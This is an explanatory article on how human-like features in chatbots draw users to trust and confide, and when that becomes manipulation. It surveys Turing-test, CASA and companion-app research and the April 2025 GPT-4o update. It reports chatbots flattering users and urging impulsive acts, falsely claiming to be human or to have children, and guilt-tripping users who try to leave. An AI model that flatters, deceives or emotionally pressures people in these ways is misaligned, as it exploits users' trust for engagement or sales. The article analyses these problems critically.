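# Anthropomorphic seduction: when human-like features in AI chatbots become manipulative

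## What is anthropomorphic seduction?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. People use them to write, look things up and plan, and many also talk to them about private matters. Suppose a man opens one to plan the week's meals and mentions that he snapped at his daughter over dinner and feels like a bad father. Within seconds, the chatbot replies that this sounds like a hard night and that he obviously cares about her a great deal, and asks what happened before dinner. He writes three more paragraphs, including something about his marriage that he has told nobody, though he never thinks a person is typing.

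Anthropomorphic seduction is the pull that human-like features exert on users to trust, confide in and stay with a system, even when they know it is a machine. A human-like feature is anything in a chatbot's wording, voice, timing, persona or behaviour that makes it seem like a person, such as the sympathy, the compliment and the follow-up question that draw the man on. The older term, anthropomorphism, means attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human, as people do when they say a car "refuses" to start. The exchange has not harmed the man, and he may sleep better for it, but a company could use the same pull to get trust, secrets, time or money that he would not otherwise give.

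Sandra Peter and Kai Riemer of the University of Sydney and Jevin West of the University of Washington coined the term, according to *With AI, instead of super intelligence, we've created super communicators* (2025), a University of Sydney news release about their paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

### From fluent conversation to manipulation

In *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, Peter, Riemer and West (2025) begin by observing that large language models, the systems inside chatbots, now often write more persuasively and empathetically than people. The models also infer a user's traits from text and imitate human conversation so well that people struggle to tell the difference. The researchers stress that none of this involves any real empathy or social understanding.

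The Turing test provides direct experimental support for the claim about imitation. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if a judge who converses with it in text cannot reliably tell it from a human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants talk for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then pick the person. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a human-like persona. They picked ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

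In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested whether judges could tell ChatGPT 5.2 from a human in Finnish. They thought the language might make the chatbot easier to detect, since Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday speech differs markedly from the written standard. In 36 games in May 2026, judges identified the human correctly 17 times and wrongly 16 times, with three undecided. Many judges took slang and loose grammar as signs of a human, and judgements based on language were wrong more often than right. A sample of 36 games could easily miss a modest ability to tell the two apart, but probably not a large one.

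In *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, an article for general readers, Peter, West and Riemer (2025) observe that users trust chatbots enough to disclose highly personal information. They argue that this trust, combined with chatbots' persuasive skill, makes large-scale manipulation possible, from disinformation to sales. A chatbot can work on far more people at once than a human con artist can. Their example is a trusted companion that casually recommends a product mid-conversation. They add that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, found its Claude 3 model most persuasive when researchers allowed it to make things up.

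Some of these steps are better supported than others. People also type secrets into search engines, which aren't human-like, so disclosure alone does not show that human-likeness caused it. The claims about mass manipulation describe what could happen more than what has happened. When the article appeared, ChatGPT had begun to recommend products to users who asked about them, but unrequested recommendations were still a prediction.

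*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* argues, roughly, for telling people not to anthropomorphise AI systems. Peter and colleagues expect such advice to "fall flat". Anthropomorphism used to be something people did to an object, so they could be told to stop. Now, they argue, the systems themselves display human-like qualities.

This reasoning blurs two things that *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) separates, the human habit of attributing qualities to a system and the behaviour the system exhibits. A user can accept that the output reads exactly like sympathy and still deny that anything is feeling sympathy. The advice therefore remains true. Peter, Riemer and West need only the weaker claim that the advice will not work, because every new line of the conversation renews the impression the user is trying to correct. That is a psychological claim that people can test.

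Peter, Riemer and West then ask whether designers should make chatbots more human-like or less. As benefits of human-likeness, they mention legal and public health information pitched at each reader's level, tutors that teach by questioning, and conversations that talk people out of conspiracy theories. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) adds better adherence in online healthcare and a stronger bond between patient and treatment in psychiatry. In *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*, Casserini and Facchini (2026) found both worries about deception, over-reliance and exploitative relationships, and arguments that human-like interaction can support autonomy, well-being and inclusion. In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind judge the effects often benign, but warn that emotional connection can lead users to rely on a system in ways that compromise their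 privacy and autonomy. Peter, Riemer and West do not choose a side, but call for work on design, use and regulation together, including a rating of how human-like each system is.

### Being fooled and knowing better

Much of the alarm in the 2025 paper is about users who "cannot tell the difference" between a human and a machine, but the father in the example easily can. Writers on the subject often treat these two situations as the same, though they call for different remedies.

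Being fooled is the simpler of the two. *Chatbots Are Not People*, published in 2023 by the American consumer group Public Citizen, gives examples. A chatbot named Brenda dealt with customers for thousands of rental and sale properties and insisted "I'm real!" when they asked. Google's telephone assistant Duplex, which debuted in 2018, said "um" and "uh" in one recorded call and told a restaurant employee that it was Irish. An honest label would correct the false belief in both cases, provided the person noticed it. A Turing test measures only this kind of deception.

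The father would learn nothing new from a label identifying the chatbot as an AI. Peter and colleagues support a legal duty to disclose that a system is an AI, but concede that disclosure "will not be enough".

The oldest record of someone responding socially to a program she knew to be a program comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that scanned each typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence using a template and rearranged the pieces into a reply. "I am very unhappy these days" matches the template "I am" plus anything, so the program could return "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" without any representation of unhappiness. When it found no keyword, it made a remark without content or returned to something the user had typed earlier. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this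 role because a therapist who hears about a boat ride can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats, since the patient assumes the question has a purpose. He pointed out that the speaker supplies this assumption, and that it maintains the speaker's sense of being heard.

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA and, as he wrote in 1967, knew that she was talking to a machine. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. The story has become a founding anecdote, but the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), which accepts that she used the program, could not identify her. It also shows that Weizenbaum tidied up the archive version of his famous sample dialogue, which features an unnamed "young lady", before it was printed. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) add that popular accounts underrate ELIZA's architecture. Still,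 the program had a far narrower range than a modern chatbot. Weizenbaum wrote early on that ELIZA showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding", as quoted in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*. Later writers named the tendency to read understanding into a program's words the ELIZA effect.

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University set out to measure how common the secretary's response is, under the slogan "computers are social actors". For *Can computers be teammates?* (1996), Nass, Fogg and Moon asked 56 students to rank twelve objects by their usefulness for surviving in a desert and then to discuss the ranking with a computer. The computer's ranking differed from each student's by a fixed formula, and its comments were identical for everyone. The experimenters told half the students that they and the computer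 would receive the same evaluation. Those students found the computer's information better and friendlier than the other students did, and they moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. Merely calling the student and computer the "blue team" had no effect. The researchers stressed that people behave this way while knowing that the machine does not warrant it. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) attributed such results to people applying social rules mindlessly.

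The most famous of these experiments did not replicate. In the 1994 original, students took a lesson and a test on a desktop computer, which then praised its own teaching. Ten students rated the computer on the same machine, and ten others rated it on an identical one in the next room. Ratings were higher on the same machine, averaging 5.6 against 4.5, as if the students were being polite to it. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 participants and got an average of 5.7 in both groups. She concludes that people respond socially to technology while it is new. She also acknowledges that modern participants may have been polite on both machines because they assumed that all computers share data.

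*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the old finding should still apply to chatbots, which are new and give far richer social cues. That seems right about the cues, since the desktop in the experiment had no voice, expressed no emotion and called itself "this computer" rather than "I". The replication counts more against the claim by Nass's group that everyone responds socially to computers, automatically and regardless of experience. If the response to desktops faded, the response to chatbots may fade too, though there is little sign of that so far. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users kept ascribing beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledged had none, most robustly when the system produced language and reacted to what they had typed.

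Public Citizen addressed both situations two years before the Sydney paper. It called human-like systems "counterfeit people", a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that suggests forgery, but argued that even a clearly labelled chatbot can mislead by suggesting a mind behind the words. It also borrowed the term "dishonest anthropomorphism" from Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who use it for designs that abuse people's tendency to respond to a machine as they would to a human, even when they know what it is. The idea behind anthropomorphic seduction therefore predates the term, but the emphasis has changed. Dishonest anthropomorphism is something a designer does, whereas seduction can be present even when nobody is abusing anything. The point at which using it becomes manipulation is disputed.

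### How a chatbot gets its manner

Public Citizen says companies could remove the human-like features of their products if they wanted to. Companies do control much of a chatbot's manner, although they do not write it from scratch.

A large language model begins as a predictor of text. It learns from an enormous quantity of human writing which token, a word or part of a word, is likely to come next. Because that writing is full of sympathy, opinion and gossip, a model that predicts it well can produce all three. Public Citizen points out that back-and-forth conversation is a genre, like the love letter or the legal brief. When a user tells a chatbot about a bad evening with their daughter, kind words are a likely continuation.

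A model in this raw state is an unreliable chatbot because it may continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples to change how it behaves. Here, the examples show an assistant answering a user. Preference training usually follows. Human raters or users compare answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones they prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* argues that this stage probably makes chatbots seem more like people, because raters reward helpfulness and a system is easier to use when it talks as people do. But talking this way also gives users many small false signals. For example, "I'm sorry" implies an emotional life, and even "I" implies that there is someone to refer to.

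The last layer, the system prompt, needs no training. It is a set of written instructions that the company running a product places before the conversation, normally out of the user's sight, and it can set a name, a tone or a whole character. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that performance in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests dropped sharply without the instruction to adopt a persona. The Finnish team, Segersven and Henttonen, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the rules of the game and used the persona instructions it generated. Some of what makes a chatbot seem human is therefore easy to add or remove.

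A well-known side effect of preference training is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model that learns from their preferences can learn to agree. Sycophancy differs from warmth. A warm reply could tell the father that he owes his daughter an apology, whereas a sycophantic one would assure him that anybody would have snapped, whatever he had done. *Tool or Companion?* warns that sycophancy and excessive validation can reinforce harmful patterns of thought, including delusions.

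### Companion apps and general assistants

The father was using a general assistant, a chatbot sold for many tasks. A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, is sold as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika's maker advertises "the A.I. companion who cares". Customers come to such an app for the bond, and the chatbot may encourage it by claiming affection, telling stories about itself and appearing invested in the user's life. Researchers call this relationship-seeking behaviour. A bond with a general assistant may instead grow out of its help with something else.

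People turn to both kinds of product for companionship and emotional support, as *Tool or Companion?* notes, and *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of users' own accounts, treats companionship and assistance as ends of a spectrum. The distinction between the two kinds still matters when interpreting the evidence. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of 58 sources, sorted them by type of system and found that the strongest evidence was for short-term symptom relief from chatbots built for therapy. Evidence that open-ended companions reduce loneliness in the long term was only emerging. A trial of a therapy chatbot is therefore weak evidence for the benefits of Replika, and a survey of people who sought an artificial partner is weak evidence about someone who wanted help planning meals.

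## Which features make a chatbot seem human, and why do companies add them?

The father's chatbot drew him out with sympathy, a compliment and a question, but chatbots have many more ways of seeming human. To catalogue them, DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, gathered 395 exchanges between people and chatbots from 50 sources, mostly news stories and social media posts. An exchange qualified if somebody had called the chatbot human-like or the interaction harmful. At least two researchers marked up each reply, and the team sorted the results into 19 types of expression. Together with features outside the text, such as avatars, these types fall into six broad groups, each with a sample line from the collection:

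| Features | Sample line | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reference, claimed feelings and experiences | "Yes, I absolutely experience qualia when I eat pizza!" | Google's Gemini |
| Warmth and validation | "That's totally understandable. Life can be a lot sometimes" | Inflection's Pi |
| Follow-up questions and self-disclosure | "What a coincidence! Someone also refused me today" | Microsoft's XiaoIce |
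| Memory of the user | "So, how are you doing this morning, Dee?" | Replika |
| Name, avatar and voice | "Hello, this is Bing." | Microsoft's Bing Chat |
| Timing, typos and informal style | "Oh, for crying out loud." | OpenAI's GPT-4 |

Qualia are the felt qualities of an experience, such as the taste of pizza. XiaoIce produced its line after a user typed "She refused me today".

Akbulut and colleagues make a simpler distinction, between how a chatbot describes itself in human terms and how it treats the user. A sceptical user can catch the pizza claim because it is a false description of the chatbot, but scepticism doesn't help with "Life can be a lot sometimes", which says nothing false about the chatbot. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) calls simulated empathy, claims of similarity to the user and romantic hints "relational statements".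 These statements encourage people to stop thinking of the system as a tool and to treat it as a social being.

Removing self-reference from a chatbot is hard, because even a denial refers to a self. DeVrio and colleagues point out that "I'm just a language model!" suggests a speaker able to assess itself. Expressions of doubt such as "not quite sure" have the same effect, though they may also stop a user from relying on a wrong answer. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, which identifies 17 behaviours in more than 2,000 ChatGPT replies, even counts "I apologize for the confusion" as human-like. Both teams describe their own reading as generous. Almost any polite reply would qualify by that standard, so the total number of human-like features in a chatbot is not very informative. It is more useful to know which features it shows, and how often.

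A chatbot can remember what a user has said, or only seem to. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user tell OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks while working on a project, and then talk only about schedules and requirements. When the user later mentioned having to find the project's marking guide, the reply included "If searching starts another panic attack, stop, ground yourself". The experiment involved no real users, who might find such a reply attentive or intrusive. A warm manner can also make a chatbot seem to remember. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that even when chatbots had no access to earlier conversations, people rated relationship-seeking versions about 13 points out of 100 more personalised.

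Designers add names, avatars, voices and typing icons to the product around the model. *Humanizing Machines* treats all human-like features as design choices. It divides them into four kinds of cue, which *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) sums up as looking, talking, acting and thinking like a human. Informal style is harder to classify, because slang, which the Finnish judges took as a sign of a human, can come from a designer's instruction or from the training text.

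### What users notice

The features researchers classify as human-like may not be the ones users respond to. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 1,100 people in ten countries each chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes, in their own language, about everyday subjects such as food. Participants knew it was a chatbot, and it had been instructed not to pretend to be human. Afterwards, about 68% rated it somewhat or completely human-like, and 25% rated it machine-like. On other scales, 78% rated it empathetic and 75% conscious.

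The participants then described in their own words what had made them feel they were or were not talking to a human. The researchers drew up a list of themes from a sample of the answers and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify those themes in every answer. Conversation flow came up in 32.1% of answers, the chatbot's grasp of the user's perspective in 24.4%, and response speed in 22.5%. Empathy came up in only 5.5%. Fewer than 0.5% of participants mentioned consciousness, and the same was true of warmth.

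Three-quarters of the participants rated the chatbot conscious when given a scale that used the word, but almost nobody brought up consciousness unprompted. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suspect that the scale itself suggested the idea, which is a good reason to be wary of surveys that report how many users think chatbots are conscious. The open answers have limits too. The tally includes mentions in either direction, so someone who wrote that no human types that fast is part of the 22.5%. Warmth also matters little in a chat about cooking, whereas the father might have put it first.

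Ratings of the chatbot's human-likeness varied by country, averaging 3.98 on a five-point scale across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. How much people already used AI made no significant difference. This seems to conflict with the idea that social responses to a technology wear off with familiarity, although a single survey cannot show how people's responses change over time.

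The researchers also asked what participants would like in future, and 76.2% wanted a chatbot more human-like than the one they had just used, which had been instructed not to claim human traits. Given what people said they noticed, "more human-like" may well have meant a smoother conversation rather than more talk of feelings. Either way, a company has a reason to add human-like features even if it doesn't intend to exploit customers, because most customers say they want those features.

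### What chatbots do over several messages

Tests that send one message and grade one answer miss how a conversation flows. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) built a longer test, AnthroBench, in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*. An AI model played the user in 960 conversations, each five exchanges long, with each of four assistants from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large. Three models then checked every reply for 13 human-like behaviours, and a word count covered a fourteenth, the use of first-person pronouns.

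The four assistants behaved similarly. Validation and first-person pronouns were the only behaviours to appear in more than half of every assistant's messages. Human-like behaviour was most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching, and less frequent in those about careers or trips. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening exchange, so a single-message test would have missed them. After an assistant showed one human-like behaviour, others also became more likely in its next reply. The absolute rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the opening messages were written to elicit human-like answers, with questions such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?"

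Chatbots that validate users equally often can still differ in whether they encourage human relationships. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four models with 368 messages based on Reddit users' accounts of companionship with AI. One message thanked the chatbot as "the only one who truly understands me". The reply from Google's Gemma included "It really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)" and ended with "I'm here." Claude's reply began just as warmly but went on to encourage the user to "nurture the human connections in your life too". Across the full set of messages, all four models strengthened the bond much more often than they set limits.

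Newer models show the same tendency. Kwok and colleagues compared eight of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with people offering emotional support in a published collection of conversations. All eight scored higher than the people on empathy, validation, agreement and efforts to keep the conversation going. But at least one model scored lower on human-like self-description, which is unsurprising because people have their own lives to refer to.

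The human supporters also adjusted more readily when the user stepped back from a painful subject. One told a student that their anxiety about a test was valid, then asked "What was your score?" when the conversation turned to marks. Early in another conversation, GPT-4.1 responded to a remark about a tight budget with practical encouragement. When the budget came up again after the user had confided something painful, it offered consolation. The size of the gap between people and models is uncertain because AI models played the users and did the scoring, and the human conversations covered other topics. But on those four measures, every model differed from the people in the same direction.

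A chatbot can be warmer than a person would be without being more helpful. *CompanionBench* (2026), which tests how well chatbots provide companionship in Chinese and English, ranked models built for role-play near the bottom, even though they were the most immersive.

### Where the features come from

Companies create some human-like features through the written instructions they give a model. To check that their test measured something users perceive, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 people each talk to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one told to show many human-like behaviours and the other told to show few. On average, people rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. In a separate rating of transcripts, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 4.46 when it played the user, while the assistants it talked to averaged 3.47. The assistant a company sells can therefore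 be much less human-like than its underlying model could be.

Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that companies encourage friendliness in their models but train them not to mention a family or a childhood. That would fit the research for *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, in which direct questions about inner states often produced disclaimers such as "I don't have feelings or relationships the way humans do". The researchers had to use indirect questions and role-play to get other answers.

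Other human-like features are unintended. In 2024 Meta's chatbot claimed to have a child in a New York City public school, and on another occasion it mentioned an "almost-new portable air conditioning unit" that it had never ended up using. Developers probably didn't plan either claim, and the model may have picked them up from similar posts people write online. *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF* (Cheng, DeVrio and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes human-like behaviour that developers design from behaviour that is a by-product of how they build and train a model.

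Preference training then adjusts what the model has already learned. Raters are likely to reward warm replies and mark down impersonal ones. But they typically judge single conversations, and Kirk and colleagues argue that relationship-seeking behaviour is most appealing in that setting. In their trials, the appeal faded over a month of use. Cheng and colleagues add that the procedure does not test whether a sentence that suits a person also suits a machine. In the test by Kaffee and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini answered the grateful user with "I'm here anytime". This would be a generous promise from a friend with other things to do, but a chatbot gives up nothing by making it.

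Relationship-seeking behaviour has also increased. Kirk and colleagues put 100 test prompts to 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21), or about a fifth of the scale over two years. GPT-4.1 was the only judge, so the result depends on how well its scores capture relationship-seeking. Single-conversation ratings could have driven the increase, but so could a general improvement in imitating human writing, including its warmth.

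### What companies gain

Human-like features can be profitable, whatever their origin. In *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust*, Olof-Ors and Smit (2025) write that people who turn to a chatbot to meet an emotional need come back, which on a companion app means they keep subscribing. "You can't ignore me forever!", a Replika line that DeVrio and colleagues collected, serves the company's interest in keeping customers whether or not anybody planned it. Chatbots can also help sell other things. Olof-Ors and Smit cite research in which talking to a chatbot in an online shop increased customers' trust, brand loyalty and intention to buy.

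Olof-Ors and Smit are more concerned about personal data. They draw on Shoshana Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism, in which companies profit by collecting data about people to predict and shape their behaviour. Someone who treats a chatbot as a friend shares such data more often and more accurately than someone who only looks things up. Olof-Ors and Smit also expect people who feel friendly towards a product to be less keen on regulating it, though this is still conjecture.

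Not all of these motives lead companies to want longer conversations. A company that charges a flat subscription fee wants users to renew, but it has no direct interest in longer conversations because each message adds slightly to its computing costs. A company that sells advertising does, because longer conversations give it more chances to learn about users and show them ads.

Peter and colleagues note that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has signalled that he would like "AI friends" to make up for missing human contact, and that OpenAI has been working to make its systems more engaging and personable. Olof-Ors and Smit go further and treat the hold that chatbots have on people as intended, but their evidence shows only that companies benefit from it. A company could produce the same effect without planning to, by measuring what users like and keeping whatever scores well.

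### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of one such case. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Complaints about the tone followed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

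The cause lay in the training, where OpenAI scores a model's responses using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI concluded that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

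Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The episode supports the worry about training on short-term approval, although OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes. The new version's main fault was sycophancy, not warmth. The episode also gives some reason to doubt that companies will keep whatever pleases users. People in the trial seemed to like the new version, but it drew enough complaints within days of its full release that OpenAI withdrew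 it.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression. It also acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. About a year and a half later, its GPT-5.6 Sol was among the eight models that Kwok and colleagues found more agreeable than human supporters.

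Major providers now let users partly choose how human-like a chatbot seems, with settings that range from warm and friendly to professional and robotic, as Kirk and colleagues note. These settings suit people who want more human-likeness as well as those who want less. But users choose early on, when a warm manner is most appealing, and the company still sets the default for everyone who never opens the settings.

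## When does building rapport become manipulation?

A company that sets a chatbot's default manner decides how much rapport, or ease and goodwill, the chatbot builds with users. Rapport is often good, and people want it from doctors and teachers too. But a company can also misuse it, and it is hard to say where misuse begins.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her mother is seriously ill. The chatbot's memory feature keeps the fact, and over the next few weeks she receives four messages:

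- "How is your mother today?"
- "I've been worrying about your mother."
- "Who will you talk to about your mother if you go?" (This appears when she tries to cancel her subscription.)
- "You sound worn out from caring for your mother. The sleep course in our premium plan might help."

All four use the same fact about her in the same friendly tone. Few people would mind the question, but many would mind the cancellation message. Explaining the difference requires a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers someone reasons, and with coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. Many kinds of influence fall between persuasion and coercion, including some that nobody minds, such as dressing smartly for a job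 interview. Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell which of these are manipulative.

### False beliefs

The simplest proposal treats manipulation as a kind of deception. In 1980 the political theorist Robert Goodin suggested asking whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the person's presumed will. Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia article, widened the idea in 1996. He argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. For example, a belief should be true and an emotion should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make them fall short of those ideals, as Shakespeare's Iago does when he leads Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. By this standard, a message is manipulative if it leads the woman to believe something false or to feel something her situation doesn't call for.

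"How is your mother today?" passes, since it states nothing. "I've been worrying about your mother" is false, because the system did no worrying between conversations. The sleep course passes if it might help and she can tell she is reading an advertisement. The cancellation message contains no falsehood, so checking only for false beliefs would miss it. Under Noggle's wider version, it is manipulative if it makes her feel guilty towards the chatbot, because guilt about leaving a piece of software is out of place.

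Ethicists debated claims like "I've been worrying" in the context of robots before today's chatbots existed. Sherry Turkle holds that robots that laugh, cry or express concern trick people into sensing a mutual relationship where there is none. In *The march of the robot dogs*, Robert Sparrow blames the owner as well as the maker. He argues that owners must delude themselves about a robot pet to benefit much from it, which breaches a weak duty to see the world accurately, and that designing such pets is unethical to the extent that the design encourages the delusion. This standard seems harsh on the woman whose mother is ill, because it implies that she does something slightly wrong if she takes comfort from the chatbot's claim to be worried.

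Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, takes a more lenient view of simulated feeling. A robot can deceive by misdescribing the outside world, displaying a feeling or capacity it lacks, or concealing one it has. Danaher thinks displaying a missing feeling is usually not a worrying form of deception, because for ethical purposes people should judge inner states by behaviour. He considers concealment far worse, a form of betrayal, and discusses a robot whose eyes turn away from the user while a hidden camera keeps recording.

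If Danaher is right, the sleep course deserves more suspicion than the chatbot's claim to have been worrying. A company might have its chatbot ask after the mother partly to learn when the daughter is tired enough to buy something, and the friendly question would then hide that purpose, much as the averted eyes did. Still, judging the chatbot by its behaviour doesn't fully justify "I've been worrying", because it did nothing between conversations.

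People also say such things out of politeness. Danaher describes a proposal by Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell that a statement is deceptive only if it breaks the norms of the conversation and serves an ulterior motive. Telling a friend who wrote a bad poem "you must have put a lot of work into it" does neither. The chatbot's expression of worry could be seen as the same kind of politeness, at least until it starts helping to sell renewals.

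A common defence of companion apps is that users know they are talking to software and choose it anyway, much as people choose novels and plays. In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, Raffaele Rodogno draws on work about emotional responses to fictional characters to argue that feelings for robot pets need not involve sentimentality. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, treats speaking machines and computer games as a kind of stage magic, where audiences expect tricks and would feel cheated without them.

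The comparison with acting works for "I've been worrying" if the woman has chosen a companion persona and treats its feelings as part of a story. She can then be sad or comforted without believing anything false. The comparison is weaker for a general assistant, which might say the same line after a factual answer about her mother's medication, with nothing to mark the change from information to performance. It fails for the cancellation message and the sleep course. Actors don't weep on stage to stop the audience from leaving, and the woman's mother and the money she pays for the subscription are real.

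Knowing that a chatbot is software also protects people less than the defence requires. Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) each used Replika for about two weeks in September 2023 and kept a journal. All three knew that language models produce text without intent. Yet when Replika vehemently endorsed preposterous ideas, one briefly wondered whether it was being sarcastic. Another kept wanting to write "she" when referring to Replika, despite resolving not to. Three academics are a tiny sample, but they were looking out for the effect.

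### Influence that gets around a person's judgement

Another account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. Taken literally, this definition is very strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with an imaginary subliminal advertisement that makes people drink Coke without any thought. None of the four messages works like that, since the woman reads each one and decides what to do. If the definition instead includes any influence that doesn't consist of reasons, it covers far too much, including graphic warnings about smoking and appeals to imagine how somebody else would feel.

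One influential test for manipulation is whether the person could readily work out what was influencing them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Elsewhere they explain that an influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. They consider the loss of autonomy a deeper harm than any loss of money.

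She can see that the chatbot is recommending a sleep course, but probably not that the system chose this evening because her messages had become short and despairing, or that it mentioned her mother because customers buy more when a relative comes up. If she can't see this, the recommendation is manipulative, and an ordinary "sponsored" label wouldn't change that, because it wouldn't reveal the targeting. The question about her mother could fail for the same reason if the company is using it to gather such details. "I've been worrying" passes if she knows that software doesn't worry, and the cancellation message passes outright because its purpose is obvious.

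Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, thinks that cases like this refute the account, because people can recognize a guilt trip and still give in. He borrows Anne Barnhill's example of a father who openly pressures his daughter into cancelling a trip to New York by repeatedly telling her that it will make her parents sick with fear. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the "roach motel", a service that is easy to join and tiresome to cancel. Its customers usually know what is happening to them.

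Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that if the daughter could not resist the pressure, her father coerced her, and if she could, she simply acted on a bad reason. This preserves their definition but doesn't fit the cancellation message well. "Who will you talk to about your mother?" is much too mild to be coercion, and calling it an ordinary bad argument leaves out the weeks of rapport that make it effective.

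Klenk also objects that the view seems to make victims responsible for preventing manipulation, since it no longer counts as manipulation once they notice it. Governments might then teach users to spot tricks, which is politically easier than restricting the companies that use them.

The defence that users know the chatbot is software therefore works against the charge of hidden influence for the worry and the cancellation message. It fails for the sleep course, because the woman can know she is talking to software without knowing why it brought up her mother tonight.

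### Playing on a weakness for gain

Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition of attempted manipulation is trying to influence someone's behaviour by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, so it covers open pressure as well as tricks. A book on medical consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describes a case similar to the cancellation message. Without lying or making a serious threat, a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it for the sake of a better relationship with the doctor.

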